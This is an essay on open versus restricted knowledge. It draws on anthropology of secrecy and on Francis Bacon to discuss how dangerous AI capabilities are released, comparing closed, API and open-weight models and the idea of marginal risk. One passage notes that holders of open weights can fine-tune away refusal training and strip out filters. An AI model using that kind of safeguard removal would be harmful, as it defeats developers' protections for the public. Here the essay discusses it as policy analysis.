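# Open and restricted knowledge: what history and anthropology show about releasing dangerous AI capabilities

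## What it means to open or restrict knowledge

Restricted knowledge is knowledge that only some people may learn, use or pass on, by rule or by custom. Open knowledge is knowledge that anyone may learn, use and pass on. Ritual lore, craft techniques and military plans have all been restricted at times, and several companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now restrict access to their most capable systems. AI developers and governments have to choose between openness and restriction, or mix them, whenever a powerful new model is ready, and scientists face a similar choice when a result could help somebody do harm. The choice is harder than it looks because "knowledge" can mean a fact that fits in one sentence or a machine that does the work for its owner, and a rule that restricts one may have no effect on the other.

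### Secrecy as a relation between people

The German sociologist Georg Simmel, in *The Sociology of Secrecy* (1906), described secrecy as something that happens between people. For Simmel, a secret in the full sense begins when one person tries to find something out and another works to prevent it. Merely leaving a thing unmentioned is not enough. A secret sets its holder against those who lack it, and when a group shares a secret, its members must also trust one another to keep it. The entry *Secrecy*, from Harvard's Center for the Study of World Religions, combines these relations into a triad that it credits to Simmel: a person who knows, one or more people who are told, and one or more who are kept out. Disputes about releasing knowledge are mostly about who should be told and who should be kept out.

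Simmel thought secrecy was neither good nor bad in itself, since people hide their best acts out of modesty as well as their worst out of shame. But what a few people keep from many others seems precious for that reason alone, and he called it a typical error to suppose that "everything secret is something essential and significant". Secrecy is therefore weak evidence that something is valuable or dangerous. He also thought people are tempted to reveal the secrets they hold, because they feel the power of a secret most keenly when they tell it.

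### Learning, using, passing on, owning

A secret is a narrow case of restricted knowledge, in which the holders deliberately hide the content. A recipe is an example of knowledge that can also be restricted in other ways.

A baker with a famous sourdough loaf can control its recipe in four ways. She can control who learns it, by teaching it to a single apprentice. She can control its use, by having the apprentice sign a contract not to bake the loaf for any other shop. She can control whether it is passed on, by letting a cousin bake the loaf at home on a promise to tell nobody how. And she can control the physical record, by keeping the recipe notebook in the office safe. One kind of control doesn't guarantee the others. Locking up the notebook doesn't make the apprentice forget the recipe. A burglar who steals the notebook has the object but no permission of any sort, and a son who inherits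 it may never learn to bake.

In the 1990s the Church of Scientology tried to restrict teachings that had already become public. According to the Center for the Study of World Religions, the church treats the teachings of its upper grades as confidential, but they entered a court record in 1990 during the trial of a former member, Steven Fishman, and then reached newspapers and the internet. Although anyone could by then learn them, the church used copyright and trademark law to stop people from passing them on. In 1995 a federal judge ordered a raid on the home of another former member, Larry Wollersheim, who had posted the texts on his website. The case ended in a settlement in 1999, with the church still claiming the right to restrict the teachings.

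### Facts, procedures, skill and artefacts

What a restriction can achieve also depends on the form the knowledge takes. Someone can learn a stated fact, such as that dough rises faster in a warm kitchen, by overhearing one sentence. A written procedure, such as a recipe with quantities and times, is almost as easy to copy, but it helps only a reader who can follow it. Tacit knowledge, such as knowing by touch when dough has had enough kneading, is skill that people learn through practice and personal contact, and that written instructions do not fully convey.

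The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott drew much the same distinction. As Falck explains in *Romanticism in Politics*, Oakeshott separated technical knowledge, which people can put into rules and learn from a book, from practical knowledge, the "knowing how" that people need to use those rules. A commentary published by the Foundation for Economic Education relates his example that nobody can learn to cook by reading a book, because the book distils an art its reader must already know something about. That may be too strong, since many people have baked edible bread by following a book, but it does explain why people can't always use a procedure that has been published.

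The sourdough starter is the live culture that makes the dough rise. It is a working artefact, an object that does part of the job itself. A neighbour who gets a spoonful can feed it, grow it and give half away without knowing how the baker first made it, and the baker cannot get it back.

Simmel saw that access to knowledge depends heavily on whether it is stored in people's memories or in objects. He wrote that the druids of Gaul kept their teachings in songs that every member had to memorise, which took some of them twenty years, and that they forbade anyone to write the songs down. The ban protected the teachings and also tied each druid to the group, because the songs could not be learned anywhere else. Once learning is written down, a person can use it without the consent or company of those who produced it. The owner of a working artefact depends on them even less, because the owner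 may not need to learn anything.

### Where an AI model falls

An AI model is an artefact of this working kind, but unusually, it can explain a task as well as perform it. A user can ask how a certain type of computer program works and get an explanation, or ask for the program itself and get working code without learning how it works. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that people used early versions of the chatbots ChatGPT and Bard to generate malicious code. Unlike a recipe card, a model can also answer follow-up questions. Only experiments can show how far its answers can replace hands-on practice.

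A developer that wants to restrict access to a model has to guard its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model performs well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and most of what that money buys ends up in the weights. A person learns almost nothing by reading them, but anyone who has them can run the model and alter it.

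Most users never hold a model's weights, which stay on a company's servers. Users send requests through an app, or from their own software through an application programming interface (API), and get answers back. Solaiman and colleagues describe how this lets the company monitor requests, limit their number, check who its users are and block any of them at any time. The company still cannot take back an answer that somebody has already received. The arrangement also has drawbacks for users, because their data may pass through the company's machines and the model can change without notice.

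An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. As Bengio and colleagues explain, open source implies the freedom to use, study, modify and share a model for any purpose, as well as access to essential components such as the training data and code, which most developers who publish weights keep private.

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data to suit a particular purpose. This takes far less data and computing power than the original training. Bengio and colleagues mention adapting models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Users can also fine-tune a model to undo the training that taught it to refuse harmful requests, and they can delete any filter the developer placed around it. Some companies let customers fine-tune models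 on company servers, where the company can monitor what they do, but nobody monitors what users do with downloaded weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reports that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot get them back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real barrier to casual misusers. It does not stop a determined person from finding a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot fix a flaw for everyone at once, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. It can only release a new version and hope that people adopt it.

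The publisher is left with only the licence, which sets rules for how people who already have the object may use it and pass it on. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, consider such rules hard to enforce and give the example of Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

### Degrees of release

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of openness, from models kept in-house to models fully open to the public. The right-hand column below shows what each level leaves to the developer.

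| Level of release | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Decide everything |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Monitor, limit, block, repair, withdraw |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | The same |
| API access to fine-tuning | Also adapt the model on the company's servers | The same |
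| Open-weight | Download, run, alter and copy the model | Offer new versions; invoke the licence, if it sets limits |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study how the developer trained it | The same |
| Fully open | All of this, for any purpose | Offer new versions |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a 2026 work on open-weight models, draws a line on this spectrum where the weights become downloadable, and treats release beyond it as irreversible. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. In a staged release, the developer therefore publishes a model in steps, with time between them to watch for harm.

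Solaiman and colleagues caution against judging access by a model's level of release alone, because people may not be able to use what is available. By their early-2025 figures, running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own machines took at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or at least $200,000 before the cost of servers, although the weights were free and machines could be rented instead. A reduced version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 ran on a personal computer. A closed model with an easy-to-use chat window may reach more people without technical training, whatever their intentions, than an open model that requires an engineer to set it up.

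### Dual use and marginal risk

The choice between opening and restricting knowledge matters largely because useful and harmful knowledge are often the same. Research is called dual-use when its results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and the term also applies to AI models. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help an engineer repair them or an intruder exploit them, and both may ask it to run exactly the same search.

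The possibility of misuse alone cannot decide whether to release something, since nearly everything useful can be misused. Many analysts therefore assess marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what is already possible with existing means. If a library book and an older model already give the same help as a new model, the new model's marginal risk is small, even if its answers look alarming on their own. A related measure, uplift, is how much a source of help raises an individual's success at a harmful task over what they could do without it, for instance with an ordinary internet search.

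Bengio and colleagues point out a weakness of marginal risk, which is that small increments add up. If R₀ is the risk before any release and Rₙ is the risk after the nth, the marginal risk of the nth release is Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁. These differences sum to Rₙ − R₀, which nobody may have examined. If each of twenty releases raises the yearly chance of some disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, each looks negligible compared with its predecessor, but together they raise the chance by two points. Because the baseline moves with every release, the measured marginal risk depends on which baseline the assessor picks.

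### Three positions and five questions

People who accept these distinctions still disagree about what to do. Some think knowledge should be open by default, and that whoever wants to restrict it must show why. Others think some knowledge should stay out of general circulation because spreading it could cause harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the risk of harm from spreading true information an information hazard. A third group thinks different people should get different degrees of access to the same knowledge or model, an approach known in AI policy as structured access.

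Five questions divide them, and all five are at least partly questions of fact:

1. Is information what a would-be attacker lacks, or do skill, materials and money matter more?
2. Can anyone recognise that a result or a model is dangerous before publishing it?
3. How long can its holders keep knowledge back before others leak it or discover it for themselves?
4. Does openness help defenders more than attackers?
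5. Who gains power when only some people have access?

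## How societies have divided and guarded knowledge

Anthropologists have described restricted knowledge in a New Guinea community of fewer than two hundred people and in an American weapons laboratory that employs several thousand. In both places, a great deal of other knowledge is unguarded. Kelly, in *Knowledge and Power in Oral Cultures*, draws on the anthropologist Jack Goody's observation that people in societies without writing pick up most of their culture in everyday company and learn a smaller, specialised part from elders and in ceremonies. Kelly argues that control of this specialised part is the main source of power wherever nobody has great private wealth or can rule by force. She calls the evidence unequivocal, but it is better for some peoples than for others. People's reasons for restricting knowledge also vary at least as much as their rules.

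### Seven grades among the Baktaman

In the late 1960s the Norwegian anthropologist Fredrik Barth lived with the Baktaman, a group of 183 people who grew taro and hunted in the mountain rainforest of western Papua New Guinea. They had no writing, so they kept all their knowledge in memory, apart from a few ritual objects that only some senior men could explain. Barth's *Ritual and Knowledge Among the Baktaman of New Guinea* (1975) describes seven grades of initiation, the rites that admitted boys and men to restricted knowledge. The grades had no set ages, and the time between them varied. Only the cult leaders and a few other old men knew everything. Only males took part in the rites, though women supported the cult from outside and the whole population was supposed to benefit through good taro harvests, successful hunting and victory in war.

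Tomlinson (2024), in *Spirit Mediums and the Art of Suggesting Stories*, summarises the rites. Senior men isolated the novices, beat them, forbade them certain foods and showed them symbols that nobody explained. Novices passed under the legs of other men, which Barth read as a second birth, and the rites implied that ancestors make game plentiful and crops grow. In the fourth grade the men sang about warriors who had killed an enemy woman and her child. Each grade could add to or contradict what a man had learned before, so he also learned that his elders had withheld something or misled him. Barth compared the process to peeling an onion. The seventh and last grade settled very little, and men kept telling Barth that this was all their fathers had told them before dying.

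Barth thought the rites gave novices a fearful sense of some hidden truth but damaged their trust in the men who initiated them. Exactly what any one grade disclosed is hard to say, because the Baktaman did not put it into words. Barth took care not to press them for explanations, and in a passage reproduced on AnthroBase, he reported that they had no tradition of explaining their rites. He suspected that many of the explanations in other anthropologists' books exist only because the anthropologist asked for them. The Baktaman stayed silent because of explicit taboos, and also because they worried that careless talk might set off occult forces and that a rival might answer criticism with sorcery.

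A 1976 review of *Ritual and Knowledge Among the Baktaman of New Guinea* complained that Barth arrived expecting to find coded meanings in the rites and then found them. This is a fair objection to his interpretation of the symbols, which he doubted any Baktaman could or would put into words. It is a weaker objection to his account of who could know what, because he based that account on who took part in the rites.

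### Standing from teaching, standing from withholding

In "The Guru and the Conjurer", a 1989 lecture published in 1990, Barth contrasted the New Guinea initiator with the religious teachers of Bali and Bhutan. In his scheme, a guru gains standing by sharing knowledge with disciples, who can then find disciples of their own. Tomlinson illustrates this kind of teacher with Kirin Narayan's 1989 study of a Hindu ascetic she calls Swamiji, who taught followers, curious visitors and local children by telling stories.

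One of Swamiji's stories is about a sect that persuades people to cut off their noses in order to see God. Each new member sees nothing, and the leader whispers to him that everyone will mock him unless he pretends otherwise. The sect prospers until an old man has his nose cut off and tells the king the truth. The story is a good caricature of how an empty secret can survive because its members have sacrificed so much to join that they would rather lie than admit there is nothing in it.

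The conjurer, whom Barth mostly called the initiator, loses standing if everybody knows what he knows. But he must pass his knowledge on to somebody, or it will die with him. So he reveals it rarely, to a few people at a time, in what Barth called "a spellbinding performance".

These incentives affect how much there is to know and how consistent it is. A guru who runs out of things to teach will lose his pupils, so he has good reason to borrow from other teachers and keep adding. An initiator needs only enough for an occasional performance. A guru's pupils hear him often and can talk to one another, which makes his contradictions awkward. Novices who are forbidden to compare notes will have trouble spotting a contradiction, and if they notice one, it may deepen the mystery. A guru's teaching is also more likely to survive, because his pupils carry it to other places, while an initiator's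 knowledge makes little sense away from the rite and may have only one or two keepers.

People do not always fit either type. Tomlinson mentions online conspiracy theorists, who present their claims as hidden revelation but want as many people as possible to read them. The spirit mediums he studied in Canberra from 2017 to 2019 fall in between. Before an audience, they offer hints about a dead relative and leave the listener to supply the story.

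### When one man remembers the rite

Barth returned to New Guinea in 1981 and 1982 and visited several communities of the Mountain Ok, the group of peoples that includes the Baktaman. About 15,000 Mountain Ok lived across some 10,000 square kilometres and spoke six related languages. Barth's 1987 book *Cosmologies in the Making* came out of this work. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in a review of the book that Barth was puzzled by how much the communities' rites and myths differed, since they lived in much the same way and most of them recognised one another's initiations. Barth looked for differences in their ecology or internal politics that might explain the variation and admitted that he couldn't find any.

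He eventually explained this by how the rites were remembered. The communities held some of their most important rites only about once every ten years. Between performances, one or two specialists might be the only people who knew the whole rite, because men who had been through it rarely discussed it even among themselves. If a specialist died before the next performance, part of the rite could be lost. His successor then had to put together a new version from his own memories, from images he thought would move the novices, and perhaps from something the neighbours did. As this happened repeatedly, the rites of neighbouring communities would become more different even if nobody intended to change anything.

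A specialist who guards his standing by remaining the only one puts the whole rite at risk. Suppose a specialist has a one in five chance of dying between two performances, and that at each performance any surviving specialist trains a replacement for anyone who has died. With one specialist, the chance that the rite survives five intervals is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. With two specialists whose deaths are independent, the chance of losing both in one interval is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the chance that the rite survives five intervals is 0.96⁵, or about 82 per cent. These figures are invented, but the gap is large for any plausible death rate.

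The mechanism is plausible, but Barth never worked it out as a full model, which Shalizi regrets, and nobody has tested it against the spread of actual rites. A comparison within the Mountain Ok also complicates it. Tomlinson cites Barth's remark that the Bimin-Kuskusmin had an enormous stock of secret myths, arranged in elaborate cycles, while the Baktaman had hardly any myths at all. Both peoples excluded outsiders, but Bimin-Kuskusmin men told the myths during their initiations and regularly commented on them in secluded places. This suggests that secret knowledge can grow large and orderly if insiders are free to discuss it, and that silence among insiders stunted Baktaman lore as much as the exclusion of outsiders did.

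Kelly points out that leaders can adjust history and doctrine to suit current politics, but not knowledge of plants and animals, because people who act on a mistake will find out. She cites research by Minc (1986) on two peoples of northwest Alaska, the Nunamiut and the Tareumiut. The Nunamiut faced a potential food crisis every ten to twenty years, and the Tareumiut as often as one year in five. Ordinary songs carried advice for seasonal and short-term shortages. Ritual performances preserved what people would need to know in the rarer crises, such as which trading partners to turn to and how to move into another habitat. Ceremony can evidently preserve useful information for longer than any one person's experience. The drift that Barth described is most likely where mistakes have no visible consequences.

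### The right to tell

In the 1980s the American researcher Eric Michaels worked with the Warlpiri people at Yuendumu, in Australia's Northern Territory, to study how television would affect an Aboriginal community. *TV as Cultural Technology* (O'Regan, 1990) sets out Michaels's findings. He rejected the popular idea that people without writing share information freely, and joked that a future modelled on the Warlpiri system would look more like "a vast gerontocratic bureaucracy than a hippie commune writ large". Among the Warlpiri, knowing a story did not entitle a person to tell it, and those who had the right could tell it only to certain listeners. Because listeners could not separate the words from the speaker, the right to speak was valuable. Michaels described such speech as a form of capital, which individuals and communities could use to social and economic advantage.

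Television showed the same thing to everyone, whereas the Warlpiri reserved much of their knowledge for particular classes of people, such as initiated men or senior women. Satellites broadcast it across a continent, but Warlpiri knowledge belonged to particular places, and communities exchanged it in ceremonies because their neighbours didn't have it. Recordings also created an outside authority, since people could now contradict an elder by playing a tape, which was impossible when knowledge existed only in memory. Warlpiri mourning rules forbade people to recall the names or images of the dead, and a broadcaster could easily break these rules by repeating an old programme.

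Francis Jupurrurla Kelly and others at Yuendumu were already making their own videos, and Michaels did not conclude that the Warlpiri should avoid the technology. The videomakers used the same equipment as people in Sydney, but they organised the work according to kinship, sent the tapes along traditional routes and used Warlpiri rules to control who watched them.

Aboriginal people found it harder to keep knowledge restricted in court. To win back land, claimants had to prove their connection to it, and the rules of evidence put pressure on them to disclose in public what their own law required them to withhold. O'Regan reports Michaels's view that a court could in this way "ruin" the tradition it was trying to recognise. Kelly describes a claim in 2000 in which the Yanyuwa people sang their *kujika* before a land-claim court. The *kujika* is a sung map of their country and the knowledge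 attached to it, and owning it gives a clan a claim to the land, rather like a title deed. To use it in support of their claim, the singers had to let outsiders hear it.

Some rules about speech depend only on who is listening. *Hidden from women's ears*, a work on the Tariana of Amazonia, describes words that speakers must replace with a substitute if a woman is present. The Tariana language is severely endangered, the custom is fading with it, and knowledge that men once kept secret has become public.

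### Knowing and keeping quiet

People can also be excluded from knowledge they already have. In Liberia, Sierra Leone, Guinea and Ivory Coast, many communities initiate boys into the Poro society and girls into Sande. Murphy's *Geometry and Grammar of Mystery* draws on his fieldwork among the Kpelle of Liberia. The Kpelle express the duty of silence in the phrase *ífa mo*, "you should not speak it", which Murphy takes from Beryl Bellman, another ethnographer of the Kpelle.

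During his stay, Murphy heard singing and dancing from the forest every morning and evening. All the adults knew that the Sande society was initiating girls there, but they did not talk about it openly. Another time, a men's society announced that it would drive witches out of the village that evening, and that women and uninitiated males must stay indoors. Murphy sat behind closed shutters with the other non-members. He heard a high voice call from a wooded hill, then from nearer by, and finally a lot of stamping and shouting among the houses. The members obviously meant everyone to hear. Their secret would have given them little authority if the people indoors hadn't known that it existed and who held it.

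Bellman's *Secrets and the Initiation Ritual* (1984), a chapter of his book on Poro, likewise treats secrecy as more about what people may say, and to whom, than about what they know. Beidelman's *African and Classical Secrecy and Disclosure* reports much the same among the Kaguru of Tanzania, based on fieldwork between 1957 and 1966. Most Kaguru, he writes, "know more than they may publicly acknowledge". At a beer party he saw one man hit another for calling him "brother-in-law". The two men were brothers-in-law, but the word drew attention to the fact that one was sleeping with the other's sister.

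The Kaguru also kept ordinary secrets. They let no outsider near their food stores, and they lent livestock to relatives and friends so that nobody could count what they owned. Famine was frequent and neighbours were supposed to share, so a household that wanted to feed its own children through a bad year had reason to hide what it had.

In *Secret knowledge as property and power in Kpelle society* (1980), Murphy argues that Kpelle elders used the privileged knowledge they had gained in the Poro and Sande secret societies to justify their authority over the young and over the product of young people's labour. Only elders from the landowning families, however, controlled both the political posts and the ritual offices. Murphy disagreed with earlier scholars, who had seen the secret societies mainly as schools for the young or as a check on chiefs. He also thought, much as Georg Simmel did,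 that the content of the secrets mattered less than how people used the fact that they had them. In his later essay, Murphy gives the example of the mysteries of Eleusis in ancient Greece, an initiation that people guarded for centuries, where initiates saw an ear of grain at the climax.

The elders may have been sincere. In an endorsement of Herdt's *Secrecy and Cultural Reality* (2003), a study of men's houses in New Guinea, the French anthropologist Maurice Godelier says that the secrecy is not a plot and that the men deeply believe they have a cosmic power they must hide from women and children. He also says that rulers in a hierarchical society need secrecy and violence. Sincere belief and self-interest can support the same rule, and an outsider may find it very hard to tell how much each contributes.

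### Secrets with something in them

Sarró argues in *How to Do Things with Secrets* that his colleagues have taken their indifference to the content of secrets too far. An anthropologist who refuses on principle to ask what a secret is will tend to assume that people are bluffing. Sarró began fieldwork among the Baga, rice farmers on the coast of Guinea, in 1993, and is confident that they had many real secrets.

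Among the Baga, the most delicate knowledge was who descended from slaves. An old man told Sarró that there were many slaves among the Baga and that people who denied it were lying, although historians had written that the Baga took no part in the slave trade. The Baga could discuss slave ancestry only in a secluded ritual place called *afan*. One villager died mysteriously after he said in public that his son would not marry a slave, and others told Sarró that a high spirit had killed him for it. Another man killed himself out of shame when somebody revealed his origins during a ritual. Whether or not a spirit was involved, true information did serious harm when it reached the wrong audience. The danger came from what the neighbours would think, and causing the harm took no skill or materials.

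For about three centuries the Baga also used secrecy to protect themselves from slave raiders, Muslim reformers and colonial officials. They lived deep in the mangroves and spread word that they had dangerous powers. They had to advertise this reputation to maintain it, and they became famous for their enormous masks and ritual objects. The advertising eventually attracted the people they feared. Asekou Sayon, a Muslim preacher who destroyed ritual objects across Guinea, told Sarró that reaching the Baga had been his ultimate goal. He reached them in 1956 and destroyed their objects too.

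An old man told Sarró that he could not "open up our bellies", which is where the Baga locate knowledge. But with the objects and the rites gone, people were no longer sure what counted as secret, and they began to treat everything as secret. A young man with a degree in agriculture would not tell Sarró why the Baga had stopped keeping cattle, in case his elders objected. Development agencies that wanted to help the Baga grow rice met the same silence, and in 1996 a desperate French agronomist who directed one of them told Sarró that the Baga were impossible. When people are punished for revealing too much but not for revealing too little, they will sensibly err on the side of silence, and much harmless and useful knowledge stops circulating along with the secrets. Sarró found this habit weakening by the time he wrote the article, as the mangroves were disappearing and the Baga no longer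 had much reason to hide from anyone.

### Property and public goods

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can easily be kept from using it. A published theorem is an example. Much of the knowledge that Michaels described among the Warlpiri is closer to private property, because its value depends on who may tell it. The owner of a song can still sing it after teaching it to somebody else, but the song may no longer serve its purpose, and the clan may lose a great deal as a result. If every visitor to Yanyuwa country could perform the *kujika*, for example, performing it would no longer show whose country it was.

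Indigenous groups now make this argument about archives and research data. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). The name is a response to the FAIR principles of 2016, in which scientists asked one another to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Supporters of CARE don't reject the aim of making data easy to share, but they want the people the data describes to have a say in where it goes and who gains from it.

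Local Contexts, an organisation founded by the scholars Jane Anderson and Kim Christen, puts the idea into practice with digital labels that a community can attach to a recording or photograph. A community might use a label to ask that only women hear a song, or that people play it only in a certain season. The Library of Congress in Washington holds wax-cylinder recordings that an anthropologist made of Passamaquoddy singers in Maine in 1890, and its online catalogue now shows labels that the Passamaquoddy wrote themselves. These labels don't stop anyone from listening. Mukurtu, an archive system that Christen helped develop with Warumungu people in central Australia, can restrict access by showing or hiding an item according to who has logged in. Warlpiri video-makers applied the same kind of rule by choosing their audience.

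The holders claim these restrictions for themselves, often against institutions that collected the material without asking them, which makes the restrictions easier to defend than most. But they don't settle who speaks for the community. If Murphy is right about the Kpelle, a rule that everyone calls traditional may serve a few landowning families, and an archive that follows it will serve them too.

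### A weapons laboratory

In the late 1980s the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson used the same methods to study the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States. He had no security clearance, so he lived in the town, interviewed the staff and joined in their social life. He published the results in *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

New scientists at Livermore went through something much like an initiation. The government spent months investigating their private lives before granting them a clearance, and badges and fences then separated people with clearances from those without. Even cleared employees could see only the secrets they needed for their jobs. Scientists did not tell their families what they did at work. Gusterson argues that, whatever their effect on national security, these practices bound the staff to one another and set them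 apart from everyone else. He describes nuclear tests in similar terms. Designers advanced by taking part in them, and a successful test gave them confidence in their own judgement and a sense that people could control these weapons.

The comparison with New Guinea has limits. A Baktaman initiator could change a rite without anyone noticing, but a flawed bomb would fail in a desert test in front of the designer's colleagues. Livermore's staff could also discuss their work with other cleared people and write it down. These differences may explain why secrecy did not reduce weapons design to a few half-remembered procedures. After the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, Gusterson wrote about how hard it was to train new designers without the tests, a difficulty that may have resembled the one Mountain Ok ritual specialists faced.

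Fieldwork of this kind is good for learning how secrecy affects the people who live with it, but it cannot show whether secrecy prevents catastrophes. An ethnographer can observe whom secrecy brings together, whose authority it supports and what is lost when the keepers die. Most of the secrets in these studies were never about physical danger, and we cannot learn how to guard a bomb design from the Baktaman fear of occult forces. Livermore's secrets were dangerous, but Gusterson could observe only the people inside the laboratory. To find out whether the secrecy stopped anyone from building a weapon, he would have had to know what outsiders could already do, what they were missing and what they would have done with it.

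## Francis Bacon on knowledge, power and secrecy

In his unfinished story *New Atlantis*, the English philosopher and statesman Francis Bacon (1561–1626) described Salomon's House, a research institution that developed weapons and swore its members to secrecy. He imagined it more than three centuries before Livermore opened. Bacon is better known for the phrase "knowledge is power". He wrote something close to it in a passage about God, although people often take the phrase as a slogan for science.

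### The phrase and its sources

"Knowledge itself is power" (in Latin, *ipsa scientia potestas est*) appears in the *Meditationes Sacrae*, Bacon's short religious reflections of 1597, as a bracketed remark in a passage on heresies. Bacon is criticising people who think that sinful acts depend entirely on human choice, so that God foresees them but does not ordain them. He says they give God's knowledge a wider range than his power. He then corrects himself: since knowledge itself is power, they give the part of God's power by which he knows a wider range than the part by which he moves and acts, which leaves God an idle spectator of some events. The passage does not discuss science or what people can gain by learning. Bacon also treats knowing and acting as two kinds of power, a distinction that is lost when the phrase is quoted alone.

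The general idea was already old. The biblical Book of Proverbs says that a man of knowledge increases his strength, and the Persian poet Ferdowsi wrote much the same around the year 1000.

The exact words *scientia potentia est* came later, from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who had worked for Bacon as a young man. Pangle and Burns (2014), in *Bacon's New Atlantis*, also call Bacon his older friend. The words appear in the 1668 Latin edition of Hobbes's *Leviathan*, in a list of things that give a person power, and are followed by *sed parva*, "but a small one". The 1651 English edition also calls the sciences small powers. Hobbes argued that science brings its owner little standing because few people have much of it and only those who have some can recognise it in others. He ranked fortification and the building of war engines higher, since anyone can see what they do. He added that people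 credit these to the craftsman, although mathematics is their true mother.

### From causes to effects

People who quote "knowledge is power" usually have in mind an argument from *Novum Organum* (1620), Bacon's book on scientific method. He writes in its third aphorism that "human knowledge and human power meet in one", because nobody can produce an effect without knowing its cause. A known cause then becomes a rule for action. If warmth makes dough rise, a baker who wants it to rise faster should warm it. Bacon adds that "Nature to be commanded must be obeyed", which for the baker means finding out what makes dough rise and then providing it.

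A rule of this kind works for anyone who follows it. A doctor who learns what dose of a drug stops pain and what dose stops breathing has learned both how to treat a patient and how to kill one. If Bacon is right, knowledge of nature is a capacity to act, and it does not determine how anyone will use it.

The aphorism claims less than the slogan, because Bacon says that people need to know the cause, not that knowing it is enough. In the next aphorism he writes that all a person can do is put natural bodies together or take them apart, and that nature does the rest inside them. Somebody who knows the cause still needs the right materials and the ability to handle them. Even the claim that people need to know the cause is too strong if "know" means "understand", since brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. Bacon thought that the inventions of his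 day owed more to chance and experiment than to the sciences, and he wanted a method that would produce new inventions faster.

Near the end of the first part of *Novum Organum*, Bacon considers the objection that people will use the arts and sciences for wicked purposes. He tells his readers not to worry, because the same could be said of courage, strength, wealth and even light. He says humanity should recover its power over nature, and that "sound reason and true religion" will govern how it uses that power. Farrington (1964), in *The New Atlantis of Francis Bacon*, sums up Bacon's view that power over nature is neither good nor evil in itself, and that everything depends on governing it in charity. That is a large condition, and in this passage Bacon assumes that people will meet it. His comparison is also weaker than it looks, because people can copy a formula for gunpowder and send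 it to a stranger, which they can't do with courage.

### What Daedalus made

Bacon was less optimistic eleven years earlier in *The Wisdom of the Ancients* (1609), where he reads Greek myths as lessons. In one chapter, Daedalus, the inventor who worked for King Minos of Crete, represents the mechanical arts. Bacon presents him as a brilliant and wicked man who murdered a rival out of envy. Daedalus built the device that allowed the queen, Pasiphaë, to mate with a bull, and she gave birth to the Minotaur, a monster that ate young people. He then built the labyrinth to hide it, and later came up with using a thread to find the way out.

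Bacon grants that human life owes a great deal to the mechanical arts, which serve religion, the state and everyday comfort. But the same arts also produce poisons, guns and other engines of destruction, which he thinks are worse than the Minotaur. He still has hope, because Daedalus devised both the labyrinth and the thread that led out of it. Bacon infers that the mechanical arts can usually undo the harm they cause. The myth is weak evidence for "usually", and even in the myth the thread came only after the Minotaur had killed people.

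Minos represents the law, and Bacon doubts that the law can do much. It condemns certain arts, but people always find somewhere to preserve them in secret. He expects these arts to die out because they fail to do what their practitioners promise and people come to despise them, much as Icarus fell from the sky. That is reasonable to expect of astrology, one of the practices he had in mind. But guns do what their makers promise, and Bacon offers only the hope that another invention will provide a defence against them.

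### Inside Salomon's House

Bacon's chaplain, William Rawley, published *New Atlantis* after Bacon's death. In the story, a European ship sailing from Peru to China and Japan gets lost in the Pacific and reaches Bensalem, an island that no European has heard of, although its people know Europe well. An official explains that about 1,900 years earlier, a king named Solamona judged that his country could be "a thousand ways altered to the worse" and hardly any way to the better, so he restricted the entry of strangers and stopped his subjects from travelling abroad. Strangers who land may leave, but the state offers such good conditions to those who stay that it has records of only thirteen who went home. The official assumes that anyone who heard their reports took them for a dream.

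Solamona made one exception to the travel ban. Every twelve years, two ships each carry three members of Salomon's House abroad. They take enough treasure to buy books, instruments and samples and to reward people who help them, and they stay until the next mission arrives. They pose as natives of other countries. The official refuses to say where they go or how the sailors avoid discovery. He says Bensalem trades in this way for light, meaning knowledge, and not for gold, silk or spices.

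Later one of the sailors obtains a private interview with a Father of Salomon's House, who has come to the city on business that nobody will disclose. The Father says its purpose is to learn the causes of things and to extend human power "to the effecting of all things possible". By his account, the House has thirty-six fellows with assigned jobs. Twelve of them, the Merchants of Light, do the gathering abroad, so a third of the research staff work under false names. The other twenty-four work in groups of three:

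- Three groups collect experiments from books, collect them from crafts and other practices, and try new ones of their own.
- Two groups arrange the results in tables and look for practical uses.
- After meetings of all the fellows, three more groups design deeper experiments, carry them out and draw general principles from them.

The House also trains apprentices, so that the work will continue when the fellows die.

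Much of the work would count as dual-use today. The fellows test poisons and medicines on animals. They have guns more powerful than Europe's largest cannon, new kinds of gunpowder, fires that burn in water and boats that travel under it. They also produce false apparitions and illusions in a building for "deceits of the senses."

The Father then explains that the fellows consult on which inventions and experiments to publish, and that all of them take an oath to conceal the ones they think should remain secret. They sometimes reveal a few of these secrets to the state but keep the others within the House. When they tour the main cities, they announce useful inventions, predict diseases, storms, earthquakes and food shortages, and advise people on how to prepare.

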